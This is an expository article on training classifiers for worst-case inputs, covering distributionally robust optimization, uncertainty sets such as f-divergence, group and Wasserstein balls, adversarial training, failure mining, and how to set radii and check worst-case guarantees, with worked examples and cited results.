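# Training classifiers for worst-case inputs: distributionally robust optimization and retraining on failure cases

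## What it means for an adversary to choose the inputs

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label online comments as toxic or harmless, or tissue slides as showing a tumor or not. Developers ordinarily train a classifier to do well on average over data like its training data. Such a classifier can still fail badly on a rare group of inputs, on data from a new source, or on an input built to defeat it. Two families of methods address these failures. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains the classifier against an adversary, a real or imagined opponent that picks the worst data distribution from a stated set. In failure mining, developers search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong in a way that matters, then retrain it on what they find.

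### Training for the average

Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. A loss function $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ scores each prediction: the loss is low when the model's output for the input $x$ fits the true label $y$, and high when it does not. Average-loss training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the parameters with the lowest mean loss over the $N$ training examples:

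$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

People usually care about how many mistakes a classifier makes. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its mean is the error rate. But it is a poor target for training because, as Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, it is neither continuous nor convex. A small change to the parameters usually leaves the number of mistakes the same and sometimes makes it jump, so an optimizer has no slope to follow.

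Developers therefore minimize a smooth surrogate loss. The most common is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. With two classes, a model that gave the true class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, and one that gave it 0.51 has a loss of about 0.67, although both classified the input correctly. For ordinary classification, theorems connect a low surrogate loss with a low error rate. The connection is weaker when an adversary can alter the inputs. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves that the surrogates commonly used for that problem have no useful guarantee of this kind, and derives others that do, for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer.

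Low loss on the training data is only a stand-in for low loss on fresh data. The difference between the two is the generalization gap. A model overfits when it fits chance features of its sample, which makes this gap large. For example, if the data points fall on a straight line, many high-order polynomials pass through all of them but swing widely in between (Wilson, 2025, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*). Regularization discourages such solutions, typically by adding a penalty $\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$ to the training loss, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Wilson penalizes higher powers of $x$ more heavily, so the model uses them only when they are needed to fit the data. In his tests, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty matched or beat both an unpenalized one and a plain quadratic at every training set size.

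Large neural networks often depart from the classical picture, in which test error falls and then rises again as a model becomes more complex. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes "benign overfitting", in which a network reaches zero training error and still does well on test data. But good average performance gives little assurance of good performance on every group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained networks whose generalization gap was small overall but large on their worst group.

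All of this assumes that the fresh data come from the same distribution as the training data, which is often false. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the training and fresh data differ for ordinary reasons, such as a new camera, a new region or a later year. A tumor classifier was right on 93.2% of held-out slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but on 70.3% of slides from another hospital. A classifier of toxic comments was 92.2% accurate on average, but 56.0% accurate on the demographic subgroup where it did worst.

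It can be hard to guess which changes will do damage. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. When two hospitals replaced their troponin test, a standard blood test for heart damage, with a more sensitive one, there was no detectable shift. After the number of BNP tests, which help to diagnose heart failure, changed at another hospital, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. AUROC measures how well a model ranks the patients who die above those who survive; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Models also transferred from academic hospitals to community hospitals, but not the other way.

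### The worst-case objective

Distributionally robust optimization replaces the single training distribution with a set of candidates. Call the set $\mathcal{Q}$, the uncertainty set, and let $Q$ stand for any one distribution in it. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

The formula reads from the inside out. For a fixed classifier and a fixed $Q$, the expectation is the classifier's average loss on data from $Q$. The maximum goes through the whole set and takes the highest such average, which is the worst-case risk. The minimum then picks the parameters for which the worst-case risk is lowest. (Strictly, the maximum should be a supremum, since a set may contain distributions that come ever closer to the worst value without reaching it.)

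Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a news vendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They place it between two other traditions. Stochastic programming assumes one known distribution and minimizes the expected loss under it. Average-loss training follows the same principle. Robust optimization uses no probabilities and guards against the worst outcome in a set, which can make it too conservative to be useful. The DRO objective reduces to average-loss training when $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, and to robust optimization when $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution, because the adversary can then put all the probability on the worst input. Useful sets lie between these extremes, and researchers define them by groups, by distance from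 the training data or by statistics such as a mean.

Hu and colleagues interpret the objective as a game in which a learner chooses $\theta$ and an adversary responds with the distribution that gives that choice the highest expected loss. Their adversary can only reweight existing examples, within a budget, and the learner then minimizes the reweighted loss. In *Assured Autonomy*, by Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), the adversary may represent nature or a drift in conditions as well as an attacker. They argue for planning against it because expected performance is a weak guide in high-stakes settings, where rare conditions can cause most of the harm.

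The order of moves matters unless the conditions of the minimax theorem hold. In the formula, the learner moves first. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observe that a defender is much better off when the attacker has to move first. An attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. If the attacker can study the finished model and choose inputs in response, the defender has no fixed distribution to train on.

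### Two classifiers and one small group

Suppose that 95% of the data belong to a large group and 5% to a small one, and that a developer must choose between two classifiers with these (invented) error rates:

| Classifier | Large group | Small group | All data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 42% | 4.0% | 42% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 5.25% | 10% |

A has the lower average loss, since $0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 42 = 4.0$ and $0.95 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 10 = 5.25$. B has the lower worst-group loss, 10 compared with 42. Out of 10,000 inputs, A gets 400 wrong, and 210 of those mistakes fall on the 500 members of the small group. B makes only 50 mistakes in that group, 160 fewer than A, but it makes 285 more in the large group. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the mistakes are and on whether the small group will stay small.

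The second condition can be stated exactly. If the small group's share of future data is $s$, then A's error rate is $2 + 40s$ percent and B's is $5 + 5s$ percent. The two are equal at $s = 3/35$, or about 8.6%. If an adversary can raise the share to at most 8%, A is still the better choice, with a worst-case error rate of 5.2% compared with B's 5.4%. If the limit is 20%, B is better, because its worst case is 6% and A's is 10%. So a modest disagreement about how far the mix could move can reverse the choice, and the formula can't resolve that disagreement.

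Concentrating on the worst group can also achieve little. Koh and colleagues examined New York police records in which the task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of having a weapon actually had one. Performance differed greatly by race and location. Models trained only on the worst-off groups did not narrow the gap, even though those groups made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records for these groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing. An adversary free to choose any group would keep choosing one like that, and the learner would lose accuracy on other groups while barely improving on the chosen one.

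### Three situations, three adversaries

The simplest opponent controls only the mix of known groups. Write the training distribution as a mixture $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution of data within group $g$ and $\alpha_g$ is the group's share. The adversary leaves every $P_g$ alone and replaces the shares with any others that add up to one. Expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and no weighted average exceeds its largest term, so the adversary can do no better than put all the weight on the worst group. The objective shrinks to

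$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

which Sagawa and colleagues call group DRO. One of their test cases, the Waterbirds dataset, shows why the mix matters. They pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, mostly matching bird to habitat, so that only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A classifier can score well on such data by using the background as its clue, until the mix changes.

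This adversary can only change the shares of existing groups, so it cannot produce a group that the training data lack. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four basic kinds of shift: a misleading correlation that breaks, an attribute that was rare in training, a class that was rare in training, and an attribute that was missing from training. The tumor classifier's new hospital is an example of the last kind, and it may not resemble any mixture of the training hospitals.

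A different opponent alters individual inputs slightly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give each input $x$ a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations, for instance every change that moves no pixel by more than a fixed amount, and solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

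Here the maximum sits inside the expectation because the adversary picks a separate change $\delta$ for each input. The general objective still covers this case, with $\mathcal{Q}$ as the set of distributions that such small changes can reach. The inner problem is to attack a given network, and the outer one is to train a network that withstands the attack. Alternating between them is a form of adversarial training, which means repeatedly finding inputs on which the model does badly and training on them. Near-zero worst-case loss over $\mathcal{S}$ guarantees that no allowed change can fool the classifier on the data used to compute that loss. This is hard to achieve. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small color photographs, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes the problem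 as largely unsolved.

Real attackers also don't usually keep their changes small. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automated copyright filter. The streamer can crop the picture or re-film a television screen, because the viewers want the stream to get through and don't mind the changes. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that most papers on defenses against small perturbations study a toy game with no specific security concern. Rando and colleagues accept that resisting small changes is not sufficient for robustness, but they consider it necessary, and they value the limit on the size of changes because it lets researchers compare methods.

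The remaining kind of adversary can submit any input. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem of this kind, in which a classifier had to detect any story continuation that injured a character, and people could attack it with any text they liked. Such inputs are harder to label than slightly altered ones. A picture of a cat with a few changed pixels still shows a cat, so it can keep its old label, but someone has to read a newly written passage to label it.

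An unrestricted adversary also makes the worst-case objective uninformative. Under the 0-1 loss, the adversary puts all the probability on a single mistake, so the worst-case risk is 1 for every classifier that makes any mistakes, whether three or three million. Restricting the adversary's choices would let the objective separate these classifiers, but Rando and colleagues find no meaningful bound to impose when the goal is for a language model to produce no harmful output on any input.

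### Searching when no one can write the set down

Failure mining is a rough but practical substitute for computing the inner maximum. Developers search for failures in data they already have or by creating new inputs, then label what they find and retrain the classifier. They have no formula for where to search. Failure mining is also useful when there is no attacker. Ziegler and colleagues note that a failure can go uncorrected just because it is rare, even if the data doesn't shift. If an error occurs once in a million inputs, a training set of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

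Failure mining gives up the guarantee. Each failure it finds proves a weakness, but a search that finds none may have looked in the wrong places. Ziegler and colleagues state that the method favors models that avoid catastrophic failures if the attacks cover the space of catastrophic inputs well enough. Nobody has a general way to check this coverage. Rando and colleagues survey current defenses for language models, including adversarial training against known attacks, and conclude that none yields a system whose security can be formally quantified. The first evaluations of several defenses had overstated their strength. Failure mining is still the better tool for the unrestricted case because it can begin without a description of $\mathcal{Q}$, but its results need a different kind of evidence to support them.

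The work runs roughly in this order. Developers decide what the adversary may choose and check whether a guarantee over that set would be relevant to the classifier's actual mistakes. They train against the worst group or distribution in that set. They search existing data for failure cases, create new ones, and retrain in rounds. Then they estimate how often the remaining failures occur and decide how much they can conclude when the search finds no more failures.

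## Choosing which distributions the adversary may use

*Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022) gives two conditions for a useful uncertainty set: it must cover the distributions the classifier will meet after training, and it can't be so pessimistic that no classifier does well on all of it. These conditions conflict because each distribution a developer adds for coverage gives the adversary another option. The main sets differ in what the adversary can change: the weight of each example, the shares of known groups, or the inputs themselves. In some methods, the adversary is a model that learns the worst distribution during training.

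### Reweighting single examples

Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the training distribution $P$ and of a candidate $Q$. An f-divergence measures how far the ratio of the two strays from 1:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[f\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\right)\right]$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, so the divergence is zero when $Q$ equals $P$. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the Pearson chi-squared divergence. The ball of radius $\delta$ contains every $Q$ whose divergence from $P$ is at most $\delta$ and that assigns zero probability to every event with zero probability under $P$.

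A short calculation turns this set of distributions into a set of weights. Write $r=q/p$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]=\int q\,\ell=\int p\,\frac{q}{p}\,\ell=\mathbb{E}_{P}[r\,\ell]$$

and the condition on $Q$ becomes a condition on $r$. With $N$ training examples, whose losses are $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_N$, the adversary solves

$$\max_{r}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1N\sum_i f(r_i)\le\delta,\quad \frac1N\sum_i r_i=1,\quad r_i\ge 0$$

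An example with $r_i=3$ counts three times. The first constraint limits how much the adversary can reweight the data, and the other two ensure that the result is still a probability distribution. So an f-divergence ball represents changes in how common the existing kinds of cases are.

The adversary's best weights are easy to compute. Hu and colleagues give formulas for groups of examples, which also apply to single examples if each one is its own group. Under KL, $r_i$ is proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\gamma}$, and a binary search finds the $\gamma$ that uses up the budget. Under chi-squared, each weight is 1 plus a multiple of the example's loss minus the mean loss. The worst-case risk is then the mean loss plus $\sqrt{\delta}$ times the standard deviation of the losses, as long as the budget is small enough that no weight becomes negative. For other choices of $f$, Kuhn and colleagues give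 a dual problem whose value is an upper bound on the worst-case risk.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ replaces the budget with a cap of $1/\alpha$ on each example's weight. The adversary gives this maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses and drops the rest, so the objective is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. At level 0.5, for instance, the half of the examples with the highest losses get weight 2 and the rest get weight 0.

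These sets need no group labels. If a group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, its average loss can't exceed the CVaR, since the adversary could have put all the weight on that group. This holds even if nobody knows the group exists. But the adversary can't introduce inputs that the training data lack. The worst-case risk can also take many samples to estimate. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) attributes this to rare events that strongly influence the risk but may not appear in a sample.

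### When the worst case ranks classifiers as the average does

A more basic difficulty in classification is that worst-case risk can rank classifiers in the same order as average error. Hu and colleagues assume that the adversary is limited to an f-divergence ball with a positive budget, that it can weight each input-label pair separately, and that classifiers are judged by 0-1 loss. Their first theorem shows that, among classifiers whose worst-case risk is below 1, one has a lower worst-case risk than another exactly when it has a lower average error. If a classifier's worst-case risk is 1, so is that of every classifier with the same or higher average error. The theorem holds for both the true distribution and the training data.

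The proof relies on there being only two possible losses. Take any optimal set of weights, and replace the weights on the correctly classified examples by their average, and those on the mistakes by theirs. The adversary's total is unchanged, and because $f$ is convex, the new weights use no more of the budget. The adversary therefore needs just two numbers, $r_0$ for correct answers and $r_1$ for mistakes. For a classifier with error rate $e$, the worst-case risk is the largest $e\,r_1$ that satisfies

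$$(1-e)\,f(r_0)+e\,f(r_1)\le\delta,\qquad (1-e)\,r_0+e\,r_1=1$$

The maximum depends on the classifier only through $e$, so it makes no difference whether the mistakes are spread evenly or all fall on one small group. Hu and colleagues complete the proof by showing that the maximum rises with $e$ until it reaches 1.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the CVaR of the 0-1 loss at level $\alpha$ is $\min(1, e/\alpha)$, where $e$ is the average error rate. Classifiers A and B from the first section have average error rates of 4.0% and 5.25%. At level 0.5 their CVaRs are 8% and 10.5%, so A still ranks first, although it is wrong on 42% of the small group and B on only 10%. Lowering $\alpha$ to focus on a smaller tail doesn't help. At level 0.05 the CVaRs are 80% and 100%, and at 0.04 both are 100%.

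Since developers train on a surrogate loss, one might hope that the problem disappears during training. Two further theorems limit that hope. The first is about an ideal case, in which the learner knows the true density and can choose any measurable function. It assumes a differentiable $f$ and a surrogate from a class that includes the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses. The DRO solution then makes the same predictions as the Bayes optimal classifier for the training distribution, which picks the most probable label for each input. (Strictly, the match holds on the inputs to which the worst-case distribution gives weight, and at least one solution matches on all the training distribution's inputs.)

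The second covers real models, including neural networks, and finite data, but it requires a differentiable loss and a single real-valued output, as in two-class problems. Every stationary point of DRO training (where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of average-loss training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss has the original slope multiplied by a factor that never falls as the loss grows. That factor comes from the adversary's weights, which are larger for examples with larger losses.

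The logistic loss shows how strong this effect can be. For an example with margin $m$, which is positive when the answer is correct, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and its slope is $-1/(1+e^{m})$. A KL adversary with $\gamma=1$ multiplies this slope by $e^{\ell}=1+e^{-m}$, up to a constant shared by all examples, which gives $-e^{-m}$, the slope of the exponential loss $e^{-m}$. At a margin of $-5$, the logistic slope is about $-1$ and the exponential slope about $-148$. A mislabeled example can have such a margin when the classifier confidently predicts its true label, and it then contributes about 150 times as much to the gradient, ignoring the shared constant.

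Experiments fit this account. Hu and colleagues trained linear models on eight datasets with a KL ball of radius 0.5 and measured the worst error rate that an adversary could cause by changing the shares of the classes. This error was higher than with average-loss training on five datasets, equal on one and lower on two. On satellite images, it was 47.9%, compared with 39.5% for average-loss training. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) applied DRO to larger real tasks and also found poor and unstable performance. They identified outliers as a direct cause and modified the risk to keep the adversary from concentrating on likely outliers, which improved both performance and stability.

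Under these theorems, a ball may still change the trained classifier. A model that can't fit all the training data may make different predictions under a steeper loss. Those predictions may happen to be better for a neglected group, but the objective doesn't specifically target that group.

The ranking result does not apply to randomized classifiers. *Boosted CVaR Classification* gives an example with five models, each 90% accurate, where at least four are right on every input. Any one of them alone has a CVaR of 1 at level 0.1. If the system picks one at random for each prediction, its average accuracy is still 90%, but no input has an expected loss above 0.2, so the CVaR falls to 0.2. This helps if the aim is to avoid failing the same people every time, but it helps less against an attacker who can resubmit a rejected input until the system picks the model that gets it wrong.

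### Tying the weights together with groups

The proof fails if the adversary can't weight mistakes separately from correct answers. Hu and colleagues therefore propose a set of distributions in which each example belongs to a category $z$. The adversary can change only the categories' shares, again within an f-divergence budget, and the distribution within each category stays fixed. To make A's mistakes on the small group count for more, the adversary must also raise the weight of the 58% of that group that A gets right. A group's loss can be any fraction between 0 and 1, and two classifiers with the same average error can have different group losses.

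With the chi-squared divergence and a moderate budget, the worst-case risk has a simple form:

$$R(\theta)+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,\big(R_z(\theta)-R(\theta)\big)^2}$$

where $R$ is the average error and $R_z$ the error in category $z$. The second term measures how unevenly the errors fall across categories. Applying the sets described so far to classifiers A and B gives the following worst-case error rates:

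| What the adversary may do | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average error) | 4.0% | 5.25% |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 8.0% | 10.5% |
| Chi-squared ball, $\delta=0.5$, one weight per example | 17.9% | 21.0% |
| Chi-squared ball, $\delta=0.5$, one weight per group | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| Any mixture of the two groups | 42% | 10% |

The third and fourth rows use the same divergence and budget, so the order reverses only because examples in the same group must share a weight. The last row removes the budget, which gives the set that group DRO uses.

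Computing the inner maximum takes even less computation than before, since there is one weight per group. The hard part is choosing the groups. Hu and colleagues suggest class labels, subcategories of a class, or the time and place of collection, assuming that data collected in the same circumstances will become more or less common together. In their experiments, this version reduced the worst-case error under changing class shares on seven of the eight datasets. On a letter-recognition task, it fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the average error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. However, they trained and tested with the same groups, so these results provide little evidence about shifts that change the mix of cases within each group. If every group has the same mix of easy and hard cases, the adversary can't increase the error by reweighting the groups, so the classifier gains no protection.

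### Moving the inputs

Reweighting can't represent a new camera or an edited image, because the resulting inputs are not in the training data. Wasserstein balls can. The developer first sets a cost $c(z,z_0)$ for changing an example $z_0$ into $z$, such as the squared distance between two images. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another:

$$W_c(Q,P)=\inf_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[c(Z,Z_0)\big]$$

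where $M$ ranges over all plans for moving the probability from $P$ to $Q$. The ball contains every $Q$ with $W_c(Q,P)\le\rho$. An infinite cost for changing a label confines the adversary to the inputs.

The ranking result for f-divergences does not carry over to Wasserstein ambiguity sets. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that the learner then minimizes the CVaR of the distance to misclassification, so the distance between correctly classified inputs and the decision boundary matters. Suppose two classifiers both have an error rate of 4%, and the adversary can move inputs by an average distance of 0.01 over all inputs. If one classifier's correct inputs all lie 0.1 from the boundary, the adversary can push a tenth of the data across it and raise the error rate to 14%. If the other classifier's correct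 inputs all lie 1.0 away, the adversary can raise its error rate only to 5%.

In simple models, the worst-case risk has an explicit formula. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) considers piecewise-linear losses with inputs that can move anywhere. The worst-case risk is then the mean loss plus the ambiguity set's radius times the loss's steepest slope. For a linear classifier, this amounts to regularization that penalizes the size of the weights.

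Neural networks have no such formula, and for a fixed $\rho$ the inner maximum is intractable. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, get around this by charging the adversary a price $\gamma$ per unit of cost instead of fixing a budget. Each training example $z_0$ then has its own robust loss:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\ \big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

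Training minimizes the mean of $\phi_\gamma$. At each step, the algorithm draws an example, changes it by gradient ascent to increase the loss minus the penalty for the change, and updates the parameters on the changed example. If the loss is smooth enough in the input and $\gamma$ is large enough, subtracting the penalty curves the quantity in braces downward more than the loss can curve it upward. The quantity then has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Networks built from ReLU units are not smooth enough because the units have a kink at zero, and the exact problem is NP-hard for these networks. Sinha and colleagues use smooth units instead. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as average-loss training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

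The same quantity yields a certificate. For any $Q$ in the ball, the expected loss minus $\gamma\rho$ is at most the mean of $\phi_\gamma$ under $P$. Replacing $P$ with the $n$ training examples adds an error term $\epsilon_n$ for sampling, and with high probability

$$\sup_{W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta;z)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\epsilon_n$$

The certificate holds for every radius, but it is tightest when the radius equals the average size of the changes the adversary made to the training data. So the developer chooses the penalty on changes first and computes this radius afterwards.

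On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, every method that Sinha and colleagues tested was at least 99% accurate on clean images, and theirs was the most robust to small attacks. It did worse than ordinary adversarial training at large attack budgets, where it also has no guarantee because $\gamma$ is too small for the smoothness argument.

The small-perturbation training of Mądry and colleagues, described in the first section, belongs to the same family. A Wasserstein ball of order $p$ limits the $p$-th power mean of the distances moved. Chu (2026) shows in *Concave Certificates* that as $p$ goes to infinity, the radius limits how far each input can move, which is essentially the setting of Mądry and colleagues. For the same radius, the worst-case risk is higher at lower orders. With order 1 and radius 0.1, for example, the adversary can move a tenth of the data by a full unit and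 leave the rest alone. A high order is therefore suited to modelling an attacker who must keep each change small, and a low order to modelling a fault that badly distorts a few inputs.

Chu also examines two shortcuts for bounding the worst-case risk. One multiplies the radius by the loss's steepest slope anywhere, which gives a valid bound but often one that is far too high. The other uses the slope at the training data and is accurate only as the radius shrinks to zero, so it is not a true upper bound.

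### Letting a second model choose

A Wasserstein adversary needs a cost function that reflects which changes are plausible, and a group adversary needs predefined groups. Michel and colleagues avoid both requirements by training a neural network as the adversary. Their earlier method, P-DRO, used a generative model to represent the worst distribution directly. It works for text, but it requires exact probabilities and was too slow to use for images. Their newer method, RP-DRO, uses a network that assigns a weight to each example. It rescales the weights to sum to one within each minibatch and applies a KL penalty to the adversary when they move away from equal weights. The classifier and the adversary then take simultaneous gradient steps, the classifier to lower the weighted loss and the adversary to raise it.

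In principle this is still an f-divergence adversary, but it must compute each example's weight from that example's features. Similar examples tend to get similar weights, so the adversary can find something like a group but has difficulty singling out isolated mistakes. Michel and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on four tasks: film reviews with a planted misleading word, abusive tweets grouped by label and dialect, Waterbirds images, and CelebA face photographs, where blond men are 0.85% of the training data.

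| Training method | Reviews | Tweets | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.2% | 19.6% | 68.3% | 40.3% |
| Chi-squared ball | 4.7% | 15.7% | 68.5% | 41.8% |
| CVaR | 24.4% | 11.2% | 44.7% | 36.0% |
| KL ball | 28.1% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| P-DRO | 35.0% | 30.3% | not run | not run |
| RP-DRO | 50.7% | 53.5% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Known groups | 67.7% | 55.2% | 85.6% | 89.2% |

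RP-DRO was the best method without group labels on every task, though its lead over the KL ball on Waterbirds is well within the variation between runs. It lowered average accuracy on the reviews from 95.1% to 86.6%. The KL ball also beat average-loss training on three of the four tasks, so the theorems of Hu and colleagues do not reliably predict what a steeper loss will do in a particular network. Training with known groups still did much better on CelebA, and a developer who has reliable group labels has little reason to replace them with a learned adversary. The simultaneous updates are also not guaranteed to find the worst weights, so the final weighted loss does not certify worst-case performance.

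RP-DRO can only reweight existing examples. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) lets the adversary use new ones, but only those that a chosen family of generative models can produce. In high dimensions, a Wasserstein adversary may choose outcomes that no realistic process would generate, such as a trajectory that violates the system's dynamics. Restricting the adversary to a generator's outputs prevents this if the generator is good. The radius is measured in Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance that can be estimated from samples alone. Compared with decisions that assumed the original generator was correct, the method cut regret by 60% in an inventory problem and collisions by 50% in a navigation problem. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on classifiers, and their algorithm generally finds an approximate stationary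 point rather than a certified maximum. For a classifier, the idea is most promising when a good generator of realistic inputs exists and the expected shift cannot be described simply as a distance.

### Setting the radius

If the radius is too small, the set excludes the distribution the classifier eventually faces, and the worst-case risk may not bound the classifier's risk under that distribution. If it is too large, the learner loses accuracy by guarding against distributions that will never occur, and under the 0-1 loss every imperfect classifier can have a worst-case risk of 1.

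When the adversary changes the shares of groups, a chi-squared radius, or budget, of $\delta$ lets it raise a group's share from $s$ to $s+\sqrt{\delta\,s(1-s)}$. In the example of classifiers A and B, a budget of 0.5 raises the small group from 5% to about 20% of the data. The two classifiers perform equally well at a budget of 0.027, which raises the group's share to about 8.6%, and B is better at any larger budget. A developer probably has no view on whether $\delta$ should be 0.02 or 0.05, but may well know how much a group's share has varied from month to month and can choose $\delta$ to match. Hu and colleagues suggest estimating the average error and the unevenness term by cross-validation and raising $\delta$ until the balance between them is acceptable.

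Much of the statistical literature instead assumes that future data come from the same distribution as the sample, and chooses a radius just large enough for the ball to contain that distribution with, say, 95% probability. This radius covers sampling error and shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but more slides from the old hospitals don't make a new hospital any more similar to them. The radius can also be very conservative. For data with light tails, the standard Wasserstein radius that Guo reviews shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/m}$ when the data have $m$ dimensions and $m$ is at least 2. Halving it takes $2^m$ times as much data, which is about a thousand times as much for ten dimensions and an unattainable amount for raw images.

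Recent work tries to choose a better radius with conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to build a set that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. Guo learns a center and a radius, then uses conformal prediction to calibrate the radius. In tests on inventory and portfolio problems, the resulting sets were sometimes more reliable, but they did not always have smaller radii or lead to better decisions. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) recommends using a conformal radius only as a reference or starting value, because it controls one quantile of the outcomes and does not guarantee that the ball contains the true distribution.

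*Conformal-DRO* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) goes further and builds the set itself from conformal regions. It is meant for cases such as patients with identical records who respond differently to a treatment because of unrecorded biology, where uncertainty about the next patient remains however much data there is. Suppose a region misses 1% of outcomes on average. If the developer wants the set to contain the next patient's own outcome distribution with 90% probability, the adversary may put at most 10% of the probability outside that region. Combining several nested regions gives a finer set, and the inner maximum becomes a small linear program. The desired coverage fixes the radius, but the developer still has to choose each region's weight, and can tune the weights to the decision at hand using data kept separate from the final calibration sample.

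Zhang and Zhu designed the method for choosing decisions under uncertain outcomes, not for training classifiers. Its guarantee also requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. That condition fails if an attacker adapts to the classifier or if the classifier is moved to a hospital unlike any in the data. The radius then has to come from knowledge of what the attacker can do or how much previous sites differed.

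## Checking whether a worst-case guarantee holds

A low worst-case loss in training does not by itself limit the loss in use. Write $R_Q(\hat\theta)$ for the trained classifier's expected loss under a distribution $Q$, and $\hat R_Q(\hat\theta)$ for the training data's estimate of it. If $P^*$ is the distribution that the classifier meets in use and it belongs to the uncertainty set, then

$$R_{P^*}(\hat\theta)\ \le\ \hat V+\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\big[R_Q(\hat\theta)-\hat R_Q(\hat\theta)\big]$$

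Here $\hat V$ is the highest training loss the adversary found in the set. The optimization error $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is how far $\hat V$ falls below the true maximum of $\hat R_Q$. The last term is the largest generalization gap of any distribution in the set.

The proof starts from the fact that the loss under $P^*$ is at most the highest expected loss in the set. Replacing expected losses with training estimates lowers that maximum by at most the largest gap, and replacing the true maximum with the one the adversary found lowers it by a further $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. The guarantee holds even if the learner did not find the best parameters, since worse parameters only make $\hat V$ larger. But a developer who wants to show that no other classifier would do much better must also show that the outer minimization came close to its optimum.

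### What can break the inequality

The training data can't show that $P^*$ lies in the set. If a fraction $\rho$ of future inputs come from an unlisted source and the rest from a distribution in the set, the error rate exceeds the bound by at most $\rho$. But if all the inputs come from a new hospital, the bound may not limit the error rate at all.

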